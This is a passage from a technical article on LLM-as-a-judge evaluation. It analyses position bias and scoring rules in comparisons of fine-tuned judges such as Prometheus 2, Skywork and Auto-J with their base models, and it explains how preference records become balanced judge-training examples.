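| Mistral 7B, Vanilla prompt | 624 first answer, 76 other | 7.43% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard prompt | 618 tie, 82 other | 6.57% |
| Prometheus 2 7B, its own prompt | 395 first, 232 second, 73 unreadable | 34.86% |
| Skywork 8B, its own prompt | 346 first, 354 second | 53.43% |
| Skywork 70B, its own prompt | 390 first, 310 second | 57.43% |

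Mistral had a default verdict with each prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, as does one that always says "tie", so Mistral could score only on pairs where it departed from its default at least once. With the Vanilla prompt, it departed from its default in 76 trials, so it could have judged at most 76 of the 350 pairs (22%) correctly. It judged 26 pairs (7%) correctly.

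Averaged over answer order, Mistral's accuracy on the same 700 verdicts would be between 47% and 54%, so a single verdict was about as reliable as a guess.

A judge that guesses at random in every trial scores 25%, about 18 points more than Mistral. The paper gives 50% as the score for random guessing, which is correct only if the judge's guess stays with the same answer when the order changes. Prometheus 2 was right on 122 pairs, compared with about 88 for random guessing in every trial, so it had some ability to tell the answers apart. Still, much of the rise from 7% to 35% could have come from losing Mistral's defaults.

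Prometheus 2 had not lost them entirely. It gave 63% of its clear verdicts to the first slot, and it was inconsistent on 52% of pairs. (This rate seems to include changes between a winner and a tie or unreadable output. PandaLM gave only 159 clear verdicts, and its rate would need 204 if only outright contradictions counted.)

The paper's comparison table gives Prometheus 2 a score of 38.31, which matches its result on the knowledge questions alone (59 of 154 pairs), while Mistral's two scores correspond to 26 and 23 of all 350 pairs. The comparable score for Prometheus 2 on all 350 pairs is 34.86, which reduces its lead over Mistral with the Vanilla prompt from 30.9 points to 27.4. The name of the base model also needs checking against the files released with the judge, because Mistral has published several versions of its 7B chat model.

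A more serious problem is that the two models were given different prompts. Prometheus 2 used its own, which asked about "factual validity" and allowed no ties. Nobody ran Mistral with that prompt, so the 27 points combine the effects of training and of a different prompt.

### Starting from a base model that can already judge

The Skywork judges had better starting points, the 8B and 70B chat versions of Llama 3.1. With the Arena-Hard prompt, these scored 40.86% and 52.29% before judge training. The judges trained from them scored 53.43% and 57.43%. Both named a clear winner in all 700 trials, so the published totals are enough to work out how many pairs fell into each group:

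| Outcome | Skywork 8B | Skywork 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 187 | 201 |
| Wrong twice | 97 | 85 |
| First slot twice | 31 | 52 |
| Second slot twice | 35 | 12 |
| Signed position effect | −1.1 points | +11.4 points |
| Order-averaged accuracy | 62.9% | 66.6% |

The two judges are almost equally consistent, at 81% and 82%. The 8B judge's contradictions are split about evenly between the slots, while the 70B judge's mostly favour the first slot.

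There is no such breakdown for the Llama models. Llama 8B was right in both orders on 143 pairs. Leaving ties aside, its order-averaged accuracy could have been as low as 41%, if it was wrong in both orders on all the other pairs, or as high as 70%, if it chose the same slot in both orders on all of them. Training made the 8B model right in both orders more often, but the trained judge's 62.9% falls inside that range, so it is unclear whether a single verdict became more reliable.

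The gain of 44 pairs at 8B is too large to be chance, since it would pass McNemar's test even if all 350 pairs had switched between correct and incorrect. The gain of 18 pairs at 70B would pass only if no more than 75 pairs had switched, and the paper doesn't report how many did. The 70B gain is also smaller than the difference a prompt can make. GPT-4o scored 50.86% with the Vanilla prompt and 56.57% with Arena-Hard, a difference of 20 pairs. The Skywork judges used their own prompt, so part of their gain may come from the prompt too.

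The scoring rule also distorts a comparison with reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so answer order can't affect its verdict, and random scoring would get 50%. Its accuracy should therefore be compared with the judge's accuracy averaged over both answer orders. On that basis, Skywork's 8B reward model, another Llama derivative, and the 8B judge are about equal on the same pairs, at 62.29% and 62.9%. Under the scoring rule, the judge gets only 53.43%.

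### Position effects in current models

These are results from 2024, and few people would now start from Mistral 7B. Strong position effects have not disappeared, though they vary a great deal from one model to another. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated them with a model that gives each pair of answers a quality difference θ and each judge a position bias β. Take the log-odds, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the judge is to pick answer X than answer Y:

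log-odds with X shown first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with X shown second = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the quality difference, so β is the difference between the two log-odds divided by four. One order alone is not enough to separate θ from β, because a strong preference for X looks the same as a strong preference for the first slot.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this position bias, β, for three judges comparing pairs of news summaries at temperature zero. It was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When two summaries are equally good, a judge picks the first one e^(2β) times as often as the second. By this formula, GPT-4o-mini would favour the second summary by about three to one and Claude Haiku by about 110 to one. When each pair was shown in both orders, Claude Haiku picked whichever summary came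 second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair. For DeepSeek the counts were 68 and 38, and its estimated bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

All three of those estimates point towards the second slot, but not all current models lean that way. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare 500 pairs each in both orders, with five possible verdicts scored from +2 (first answer much better) to −2 (second much better). Averaging the two scores for a pair leaves only the slot preference, because a preference for one of the answers changes sign when they swap places and so cancels out. The average was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a mild lean to the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a strong lean to the first. Nemotron's preferences also had little to do with quality. With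 the slot effect removed, their correlation with reference scores from GPT-4 was 0.10, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen.

The same experiment helps explain why some recent tests find almost no position bias. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* gave five models pairs of identical answers and found a lean of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first slot. In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, Qwen called a tie on 99.6% of identical pairs and DeepSeek on 95.8%, yet both leaned to the second slot when the answers differed. A judge can easily recognize that two texts are the same. Identical pairs therefore expose a judge like Nemotron, which called a tie on only 42.3% of them, but they can miss a milder lean that appears when the answers differ, so a baseline should use pairs of different answers.

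A lean toward one answer slot also doesn't carry over reliably within a model family. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a later and larger relative of the Qwen model above, and found a preference for the first slot. The prompts and questions were different too, so the cause could be the model's version, its size, the prompts or the questions. Whatever the cause, figures for a related model cannot replace a baseline.

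### How prompt, format and temperature change the record

The verdict format has the most predictable effect, because it largely determines how often a judge gives two answers the same score. Gondara and colleagues had their three judges assess 15,406 answers using several formats. When the judges could only accept or reject an answer, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of questions. The share was 60% to 66% with a scale from 1 to 5, and 40% to 47% with a scale from 0 to 100. Format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge for less than 1%. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since having only two possible scores makes many ties unavoidable.

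The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on the longest scale, and between 75% and nearly all of their scores were multiples of five. Their scores tied about as often as they would on a scale with seven to ten equally used levels, compared with three or four for the five-point scale. The longest scale still gave better results than accept or reject. DeepSeek's top-scored answer was also a top answer by the reference scores on 61% of questions with the longest scale and 51% with accept or reject, where choosing at random would give 36%. If a base model gives yes-or-no verdicts and its fine-tuned version gives scores out of 100, some of the difference between them will come from the change of scale.

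A sentence in the prompt can also push a judge towards one answer position. When Feng and colleagues added a clause favouring the second position to Qwen's instructions, its split votes at temperature 1 moved in that direction. Their earlier intervention did not meet the criterion they had set in advance, so prompt clauses may not work dependably. They increased the effect of answer order less deliberately when they replaced reworded instructions with worked examples. Qwen's variation from answer order rose from 0.098 to 0.167, on a scale where 0.5 means that the judge always picks the same position. By contrast, examples made the judge more consistent in the early GPT-4 experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

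Lowering the temperature made Qwen's verdicts more repeatable but also more dependent on the order of the answers. Feng and colleagues had Qwen judge 40 pairs in both orders, with 48 wordings of the prompt. Two runs on the same input disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature zero, but the order effect more than tripled, from 0.055 to 0.178. At temperature 1, a judge with a mild preference for the first slot picks it more often than not, so some of its verdicts still agree across the two orders by chance. At temperature zero it picks the first slot every time, so its verdicts contradict each other whenever the order changes.

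The effect of temperature on measured accuracy depends on how ties are counted. The researchers collected votes in groups of four, using two prompts with the answers in both orders. Lowering the temperature to zero raised the share of two-against-two splits from 19% to 39%. In 905 of the 929 splits they later collected at temperature zero, all four votes had gone to the answer shown first. The lower temperature reduces accuracy by an estimated 1.9 points if a split counts as no decision, but increases it by an estimated 8.0 points if a coin decides each split. With 40 pairs, neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point difference between them comes directly from the rule, since a coin gets half of the additional splits right. For Gemma 4 31B, whose splits hardly increased, the choice of rule changed the estimate by only half a point.

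Letting a judge reason before its verdict can make it more accurate but less repeatable. When Gemma could use up to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) to reason, disagreement between identical runs rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, while its votes came closer to the correct answers on average. This test had only 32 questions, but a later one with 80 confirmed the rise in disagreement. Comparing a base model that reasons with a fine-tuned judge that answers immediately therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

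Unreadable output is still a problem in 2026. In one of the tests by Feng and colleagues, on pairs from *JudgeBench*, 82% of Claude Haiku's outputs contained no valid verdict. A scorer could count these as wrong, give them half credit, ask again or leave them out, and the resulting accuracies would differ widely. Leaving them out would mean judging the model on the remaining 18%, which are unlikely to be typical. When the *JudgeBench* researchers could find no verdict from a judge with the Arena-Hard prompt, they allowed it up to 4,096 more tokens. With an open model, a scorer can also take whichever of the labels "A" and "B" the model gives the higher probability. Every trial then has a verdict, but the model has no room to reason unless it writes its analysis first.

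Together, these factors can greatly change a single model's score. In the 2026 *Judging the Judges*, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 53.5% and 70.5%, with the same weights, on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. The lowest score came from combining a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders, and the highest from step-by-step reasoning alone. Fine-tuning a judge could therefore look good or bad depending on which of these setups a report uses as the baseline.

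### Remedies that leave the judge unchanged

A fine-tuned judge should also beat the best the base model can do with simple changes to the judging procedure. The simplest change is to judge each pair in both orders and call a tie when the verdicts conflict. In the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, this raised five models' agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, where human labels include ties. On LLMBar, it lowered the accuracy of all five by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

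These losses can occur without the models judging any worse, because LLMBar's labels include no ties and a "tie" is always wrong there. When a model's verdicts in the two orders contradict each other, calling the pair a tie gives up the half credit that a single trial in a random order would earn on average. Judging in both orders is most useful when doubtful pairs can be left undecided, and it may be worse than a single trial when every pair needs a winner. A test of a fine-tuned judge should apply the same tie rule to the base model.

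Telling a judge to be fair takes little effort, but it usually fails. In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to avoid position bias and be as objective as possible. Five of the six models they tested then gave less consistent verdicts when answer positions and labels were swapped, averaged over three benchmarks. For Qwen-14B, agreement between verdicts, measured by kappa, fell from 28.7 to 15.9 out of 100.

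Their own method, CalibraEval, corrects the judge's probabilities afterwards. It starts with the probability that the judge gives to the label "A" in three arrangements of the same pair:

- s₀: "A" labels answer X, which comes first.
- s₁: "A" still labels answer X, but X comes second.
- s₂: "A" labels answer Y, which comes first.

A judge with no bias would give s₀ and s₁ the same value, because the label still belongs to the same answer. It would make s₀ and s₂ add up to 1, because the label has moved to the other answer. CalibraEval looks for a function g that brings the probabilities as close to this as possible, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

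[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

Without the last term, a function that turned every probability into one half would be a perfect but empty solution. The method also requires that the correction never reverse the order of two probabilities. It doesn't need labels for which answer is better.

For Llama-3-8B, the method raised accuracy from 65.8% to 68.1% on RewardBench and from 67.1% to 70.6% on MT-Bench. Kappa, averaged over the three benchmarks, rose from 31.1 to 39.2. GPT-4o was already consistent, and its kappa rose only from 78.1 to 78.5. These results come from fitting g on the test pairs, without their labels. For ChatGPT, fitting g on a tenth of the pairs gave more than 85% of the improvement, so fitting it on a separate set of pairs should also work.

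Because g keeps the probabilities in order, it mostly moves the cutoff at which the judge chooses "A", and it cannot add information about the answers. The base model with a corrected cutoff is therefore a useful baseline for a fine-tuned judge. If the fine-tuned judge does no better, its training has probably removed a bias without improving its judgement.

Another remedy, which takes more compute, is to have a second model check the judge's work. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a "bias detector" on 1,670 examples of reasoning about biased and unbiased verdicts. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict. If it finds signs of bias, it writes an explanation, and the judge evaluates the answers again using that explanation. This repeats until the detector finds no more signs of bias or the process reaches a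 set limit. The judge's weights stay the same, so the method also works with closed models, but it requires training the detector and running it on every pair.

An 8B detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points across eight judges and four kinds of bias. Most of the gain came from length bias. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 20.2% to 92.0% on a test where the correct option was a bare final answer of about two tokens and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. The detector had trained on pairs built the same way, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. On position bias, Llama 3.1 8B judged 43.4% of pairs correctly in both orders, up from 34.6%, while its accuracy on single verdicts rose only from 60.7% to 62.4%. GPT-4o judged 61.0% of pairs correctly in both orders, up from 54.4%, but its accuracy on single verdicts fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.3%.

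### Two comparisons to run

Two comparisons of the base model with the fine-tuned judge can separate these effects. In the first, both models get the same prompt, permitted verdicts, temperature, length limit, and rule for ties and unreadable output, so any remaining difference comes from the change in the weights. The natural choice of prompt is the one used to train the judge. The comparison of Prometheus 2 with Mistral did not include such a run. That prompt may favour the fine-tuned judge because it appeared thousands of times in training, so it helps to repeat the comparison with a prompt that is new to both models.

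The other comparison gives each model its own best set-up. For the base model this means trying several prompts, with and without reasoning, and adding calibration or judging in both orders if these help. The fine-tuned judge gets the same number of attempts and the same remedies. This comparison measures what a user would gain by training a judge instead of working on the prompt. Each set-up has to be chosen on pairs outside the test set, because the best of ten prompts on the test pairs will look better than it is.

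A fine-tuned judge's lead over the base model can differ greatly between the two comparisons. If it leads by 20 points when both models use the same prompt but by only 3 when each uses its best prompt, training has mostly taught it to handle a particular prompt, and a different prompt would have helped the base model nearly as much for less money. If the lead is about the same in both comparisons, prompting could not have replaced the training. A fine-tuned judge may also win with identical prompts but lose when each model has its best one, for example if it has learned to give its verdict immediately and the base model does better by reasoning at length. The fine-tuned judge could still be worth using where speed matters.

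For each comparison, researchers should keep the raw output of every trial, the exact checkpoint and the full prompt. The Llama baselines show that scores alone are not enough. Anyone with the individual verdicts can later apply a different rule for ties, recompute the five groups of outcomes or find the pairs on which the two models disagree.

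## Turning preference records into training examples

To train a judge, each preference record has to become an example of the judging task, in which the two answers are unlabelled and can come in either order. Here is an invented record:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Why do we have leap years? |
| Chosen answer | The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun. An extra day roughly every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. |
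| Rejected answer | The Earth spins more slowly every fourth year, so the calendar needs an extra day to catch up. |

A short program puts the question and both answers into a judging prompt and picks at random which answer comes first. It then writes the matching verdict as the target, which is the text the model should learn to produce. Here the rejected answer happened to come first, so the target is B:

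| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Which answer to the question is better? Reply with A or B. Question: Why do we have leap years? Answer A: The Earth spins more slowly every fourth year, so the calendar needs an extra day to catch up. Answer B: The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun. An extra day roughly every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. |
| Target | B |

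The prompt must not reveal the label, for instance by naming the models that wrote the answers. Records that share a question should also go into the same set, training or test, so that the judge isn't tested on questions from its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning then makes the target more likely. The quantity it lowers, called the loss, is

loss = − Σₜ log P(target token t | prompt, earlier target tokens)

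The sum covers only the target. If it covered the prompt too, most of the training would go into predicting the wording of questions and answers, including the bad answers. When the target is the single token B, a model that gives B a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, have a compact notation for the conversion. They write a preference record as (x, y_w, y_l), for the question, the winning answer and the losing one. The judging examples made from a set of records D are

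D_Judge = {(C(x, y_w, y_l), J) : (x, y_w, y_l) ∈ D}

where C is the filled-in judging prompt and J is the correct verdict, A or B. Their method, SELF-JUDGE, trains one model both to answer questions and to judge answers, so they add a second set of examples, (x, y_w), from which the model learns to write the winning answer itself. This helped a little with judging too. Llama-2-7B matched 66.5% of held-out human preferences after training on judging examples alone and 68.3% after training on both sets.

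### Why the order must be balanced

It is easy to leave out the random ordering, since a simple template will print the chosen answer first every time. Suppose that a mistake of this kind leaves the chosen answer first in 80% of the examples. A model that ignores the answers and always gives A a probability of 80% then has an average loss of

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats

compared with 0.69 for guessing. To get there, the model only has to make A more likely after every prompt, and most of the examples push it that way. Telling a sound explanation from a false one is much harder to learn, so training will probably reward position before it rewards reading.

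Learning to read doesn't remove the preference afterwards, because position still helps to predict the label in this data. The best prediction combines the two sources of evidence by multiplying their odds:

odds of A = odds from the content × (0.8 / 0.2)

If a judge's position bias favours the first answer by four to one and the content favours the second by three to one, the combined odds are four to three for the first, and the judge picks the wrong answer. In the model that Zhang and colleagues used to measure position bias, a bias of this size corresponds to a β of 0.69. They found a β of −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, which is slightly weaker and in the opposite direction.

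A smaller imbalance is harder to notice. If the chosen answer comes first in 60% of examples, a model that ignores the answers can get a loss of 0.67, close to the loss from guessing. Yet a model trained on this data still learns to multiply the odds of choosing the first answer by 1.5. The A and B verdicts should therefore be counted after all filtering, and separately for each type of question. Kim and colleagues gave Prometheus 2 exactly 100,000 examples of each verdict. Including every pair in both orders, as SELF-JUDGE does, also balances the verdicts (JudgeLM used swapped copies too). If the target contains reasons, swapping the answers requires changing any mention of "the first answer".

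### Three early datasets

The first open judges differed in where their labels came from and in how their developers handled doubtful ones. For PandaLM, in 2023, Wang and colleagues took instructions from the training data of Alpaca, an early open chat model, and had five models of about 7 billion parameters answer them. GPT-3.5 compared the answers in pairs, giving a verdict (1, 2 or tie), a short reason and a better answer of its own. The researchers dropped every pair on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed, which left 300,000 examples. In one published example, the task is to give an example of qualitative data, the answers offer "customer feedback" and "a customer review", and the target verdict is a tie.

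On 999 pairs labelled by people, PandaLM-7B was right on 59.3% and its base model, LLaMA-7B, on 12.1%. That gap exaggerates what the judge learned. Guessing among three verdicts would give about 33%, and LLaMA's other scores are consistent with a model that ended up with a tie on almost every pair, though people labelled only 105 pairs as ties. Averaging the accuracy on the three labels, with equal weight for each, gives 34.5% for LLaMA and 63.1% for PandaLM when both are read in the same way, a gain of 29 points instead of 47.

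In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the training set for their judge model, Auto-J, from public datasets of human preferences. They sorted the questions into 58 kinds of task and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. GPT-4 compared the answers using the relevant criteria, and the researchers kept its judgement only if the verdict matched the human label. They kept at most 100 examples per kind of task, 3,436 comparisons in total, and added 960 scored single answers. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's training inputs because earlier versions trained with them often just paraphrased them, so Auto-J had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's judgements.

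Li and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if it matched the human label in both orders of the two answers. The base model, Llama-2-13B-chat, was right 29.8% of the time, and Auto-J 55.0%. The base model gave the same verdict in both orders 48.6% of the time, and Auto-J 83.4%, so 61% of the base model's consistent verdicts were right, compared with 66% of Auto-J's. Most of Auto-J's gain therefore came from being consistent more often. The two models also had different prompts, so some of the gain may not come from training.

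Prometheus 2, from 2024, reused an older scoring dataset with five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, one for every score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues paired the five answers in all ten possible ways, which produced 200,000 comparisons. They treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, so GPT-4 only had to describe how the two answers compared. No pair is a tie, and in six of every ten the scores differ by at least two points, so many of the comparisons are probably easy.

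To get one judge that can both score and choose, they trained two copies of the base model, one on each kind of data, and averaged their weights:

θ_final = α θ_score + (1 − α) θ_choose

The final judges use a variant called DARE-Linear, which drops many of the weight changes at random and enlarges the rest before averaging. The table compares merging with simpler training. Scoring is measured by correlation with GPT-4's scores, and choosing by agreement with human preferences, each averaged over three benchmarks.

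| Training | Mistral 7B, scoring | Mistral 7B, choosing | Mixtral 8x7B, scoring | Mixtral 8x7B, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Choosing data only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both kinds together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Merging did best in every column, though its lead for Mistral's choices is under half a point. The 0.624 average may be slightly too high, since one of its three parts is 0.659 here but 0.617 in the paper's main results. Using the lower figure would make the average 0.610. Averaging two copies trained on the same kind of data did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks, though nobody has a firm explanation for it.

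The Mixtral results also show that a large dataset can add little to a stronger base model. Training on the 200,000 comparisons alone raised Mixtral's accuracy at choosing between answers by less than a point, and on the human preferences from MT-Bench its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 66.3%. The researchers reran the base model until they could read a verdict, so unreadable output did not lower its scores in this comparison.

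### Human labels or a teacher's

Human labels come closest to what most judges are supposed to predict, while a teacher model's labels are cheaper and come with reasons. Auto-J combines the two by keeping the teacher's judgement only when a person agreed with its verdict, but this discards the pairs on which they disagree.

A judge can be better than its teacher. GPT-3.5 agreed with PandaLM's human test labels on 63.0% of pairs. The 7-billion-parameter judge that learned from it reached 59.3%, but a 70-billion-parameter version reached 66.9%. Over hundreds of thousands of examples, a teacher's random mistakes partly cancel out, but the judge will still learn any consistent preference, such as one for longer answers.

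Singh and colleagues exclude answers written by a judge's base model from that judge's training set, because models have difficulty evaluating their own output. Each judge therefore gets a slightly different training set, so differences in the judges' performance may partly reflect the training data.

### Verdict alone or with reasons

A target that contains only the verdict is short and easy to produce, and all of the loss comes from the decision. If the target also includes 200 tokens of reasons, the verdict contributes only about one of 200 terms in the loss, and the model may mostly learn to write like the teacher. The reasons can influence the verdict only if they come before it, but putting them after it lets a user stop the model as soon as the verdict appears.

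Experiments disagree on whether training targets should include reasons. PandaLM's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.2% when Wang and colleagues removed the reasons and the reference answers from the targets. The training run without them probably failed, in which case it doesn't show how well verdict-only training works when it succeeds. People preferred the second answer on 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a model that always chose the second answer would also have scored 47.2%. PandaLM's F1 score in that run was 0.315, close to the 0.303 such a model would get.

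A verdict-only version of Auto-J, trained on the same comparisons, did as well as the full judge, at about 55%, and so did a reward model. With SELF-JUDGE, adding reasons raised accuracy from 81.6% to 84.0% on preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings. Lee and colleagues placed the reasons after the verdict, so the gain must come from what the model learned in training, not from generating reasons before the verdict. Before adding reasons, they had asked for a separate verdict on each of four principles, such as honesty, and accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.6%. That change also increased the number of judging examples from about 57,000 to 203,000, so the rise could come from the separate verdicts or from the additional examples.

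Reasons are worth including if people will read them or if the questions need working out. For simple preferences, there is only weak evidence that reasons make the verdicts more accurate.

### Scores, choices and ties

A preference record doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, so it cannot be converted into a scoring example without further labels. Scores, however, can be converted into comparisons, as they were for Prometheus 2.

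Whole-number scores lose information when two answers get the same number. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, trained the raw Llama 3 8B model on 4,000 human scores from 0 to 10, and then tested whether it scored the better answer higher on RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 49.2%, with three examples in the prompt and no training, to 66.9%. They then used the probabilities P(k) that the trained judge gave to each score k:

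score = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

An answer might now get 9.21 instead of 9. Accuracy rose to 84.6% with no further training, as large a gain as the training itself had brought. Yasunaga and colleagues do not report the same calculation for the untrained model, which might also have improved a lot. Training the judge on 20,000 of its own scores raised accuracy to 86.3%.

Before converting the records, developers have to decide how to handle ties. Human labels often include them (373 of Auto-J's 1,392 test pairs were ties), and a judge trained without them will probably name a winner even when the answers are equally good. That works for a ranking or a training signal that needs a winner every time. If the judge should be able to output "tie", the training examples have to include ties in roughly the proportion expected in use, since too many would teach it to avoid deciding. Tied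 pairs should not get an arbitrary winner. When two answers had the same average rating, Lee and colleagues treated the longer one as better, which directly teaches the judge to favor longer answers.

### Doubtful labels

Filters for doubtful labels remove both mistakes and hard cases. If the teacher model's preference changes when the two answers are swapped, the label may be worthless, or the answers may be close in quality. Dropping such pairs, as was done for PandaLM, gives cleaner data but leaves the judge with fewer training examples of the pairs where order matters most. Alternatives are to send these pairs to a person or, if the judge is allowed to call ties, to label them as ties.

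Applying the same filter to the test set makes a judge look better than it is. PandaLM started with about 2,500 test pairs and removed those on which the human annotators clearly disagreed, leaving 999. Results on the remaining pairs give little information about how a judge handles close calls. Keeping the removed pairs as a second test set, with the disagreement recorded, would show how it handles them.

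### Training a judge without human preferences

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) avoided preference labels by producing pairs in which one answer should be worse. They selected 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each question, the open model Mixtral 8x22B wrote an ordinary answer, then wrote a similar but different question and a good answer to that one. If the original question is how to teach a puppy to sleep through the night, the second answer might explain how to teach it to walk on a lead. The second answer is well written, but it should be a worse answer to the original question.

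After one round of training, the judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench with the altered questions and 80.7 when the model was asked directly for bad answers, perhaps because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot.

To get judgements to train on, the researchers had a model judge every pair 15 times, with enough randomness for the judgements to differ. For each pair, they kept one judgement with the correct verdict, chosen at random, and dropped the pair if there was none. They also made the numbers of A and B verdicts equal. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the remaining judgements, with the loss on the judgement text only.

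In the next round, the new judge wrote the judgements. Since it was better than the last one, it should find a correct verdict for more pairs. Training started again from the original Llama each time, so mistakes from earlier rounds could carry over only through the data. The scores on RewardBench rose over five rounds:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
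| Base model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Trained on human labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The last row shows the same procedure using human-rated answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset instead of the constructed pairs. The constructed pairs did slightly better overall but worse on reasoning, even though all their questions came from the reasoning category. Taking the majority of 32 judgements per pair raised the best overall score only to 88.7.

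"Self-taught" is not quite accurate for the first round, because Mixtral wrote those judgements. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgements, the first round reached 81.4 instead of 83.9. Mixtral and Llama were both already chat models, so, as the paper acknowledges, the method starts from a model that can judge reasonably well.

Gains on other tests were smaller. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, accuracy averaged over both orders rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. Since the judge always picks a winner, these figures imply that its position consistency fell from about 82% to 79%. This is the reverse of Auto-J's result, because the judge became more accurate without becoming more consistent, although the drop in consistency is small enough to be noise.

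Equal numbers of A and B verdicts in the training data did not remove the final judge's position bias. On RewardBench, it scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came last, a difference of 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues don't report these scores for the base model, so it is unclear whether training caused the bias or only failed to correct it.

### When bad reasons reach the right verdict

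Keeping judgements by their verdict alone says nothing about the reasons. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that understands nothing is right half of the time, and 15 attempts make a lucky hit almost certain:

1 − 0.5¹⁵ = 99.997%

A judge that picks the wrong answer nine times out of ten would still get at least one right verdict in 15 attempts on 79% of pairs. The correct judgement is then kept as an example of good reasoning, with the same weight as one from a pair that the judge got right all 15 times.

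One example judgement in the paper gives such a reason, though the paper doesn't present it as a flaw. The question asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers have the same formula, steps and result, 35%. The judge gives both full marks on four of five criteria but scores them differently on the fifth, "contextual understanding", because one uses the phrase "percentage difference" and the other "percentage calculation". If one of these answers was written for an altered question, the alteration made no real difference, and the label is arbitrary, like the judge's reason.

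The filter can also strengthen the judge's existing biases. Suppose that the better answer is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs, and that the judge picks the longer answer 95% of the time regardless of quality. Nearly all pairs with a longer better answer pass the filter, but only 54% of the others do (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The better answer is then the longer one in 65% of the training examples, which can teach the next judge to prefer longer answers, just as an unbalanced order can teach it to prefer a position. Equalising the number of A and B verdicts corrects the imbalance in position but not in length.

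A stricter threshold removes most lucky guesses. Requiring at least 12 correct verdicts out of 15 lets through only 1.8% of pairs judged by pure guessing, but it also removes many hard pairs, and a judge with a steady bias can still pass. Reading a sample of the surviving judgements is slow but catches both lucky guesses and bias. The discarded judgements can still be used in training methods that show the model bad judgements alongside good ones.

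### How many examples

Auto-J was trained on a few thousand comparisons and PandaLM on 300,000, and more recent judges vary just as widely. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports a RewardBench score of 92.7 for a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 40,000 examples. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on 680,000 examples had the same score. A strong judge therefore doesn't need the other 640,000 examples, though they may still have helped the larger judge, since the two also differ in base model and training method. A 7-billion-parameter judge in the same paper was trained on 73,000 examples and scored only 88.2. About a fifth of the paper's training data was general-purpose material rather than judging examples.

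The choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as their number. In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), every fine-tuned judge beat the base model, but some kinds of task helped each other while others interfered with each other. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained several judges on 800 examples each, varying only the mix, and performance differed significantly. They also found that adding randomly chosen data may not help as expected. Selecting examples by instruction-following difficulty, which compares how hard the target is to predict with and without its prompt, looked more promising.

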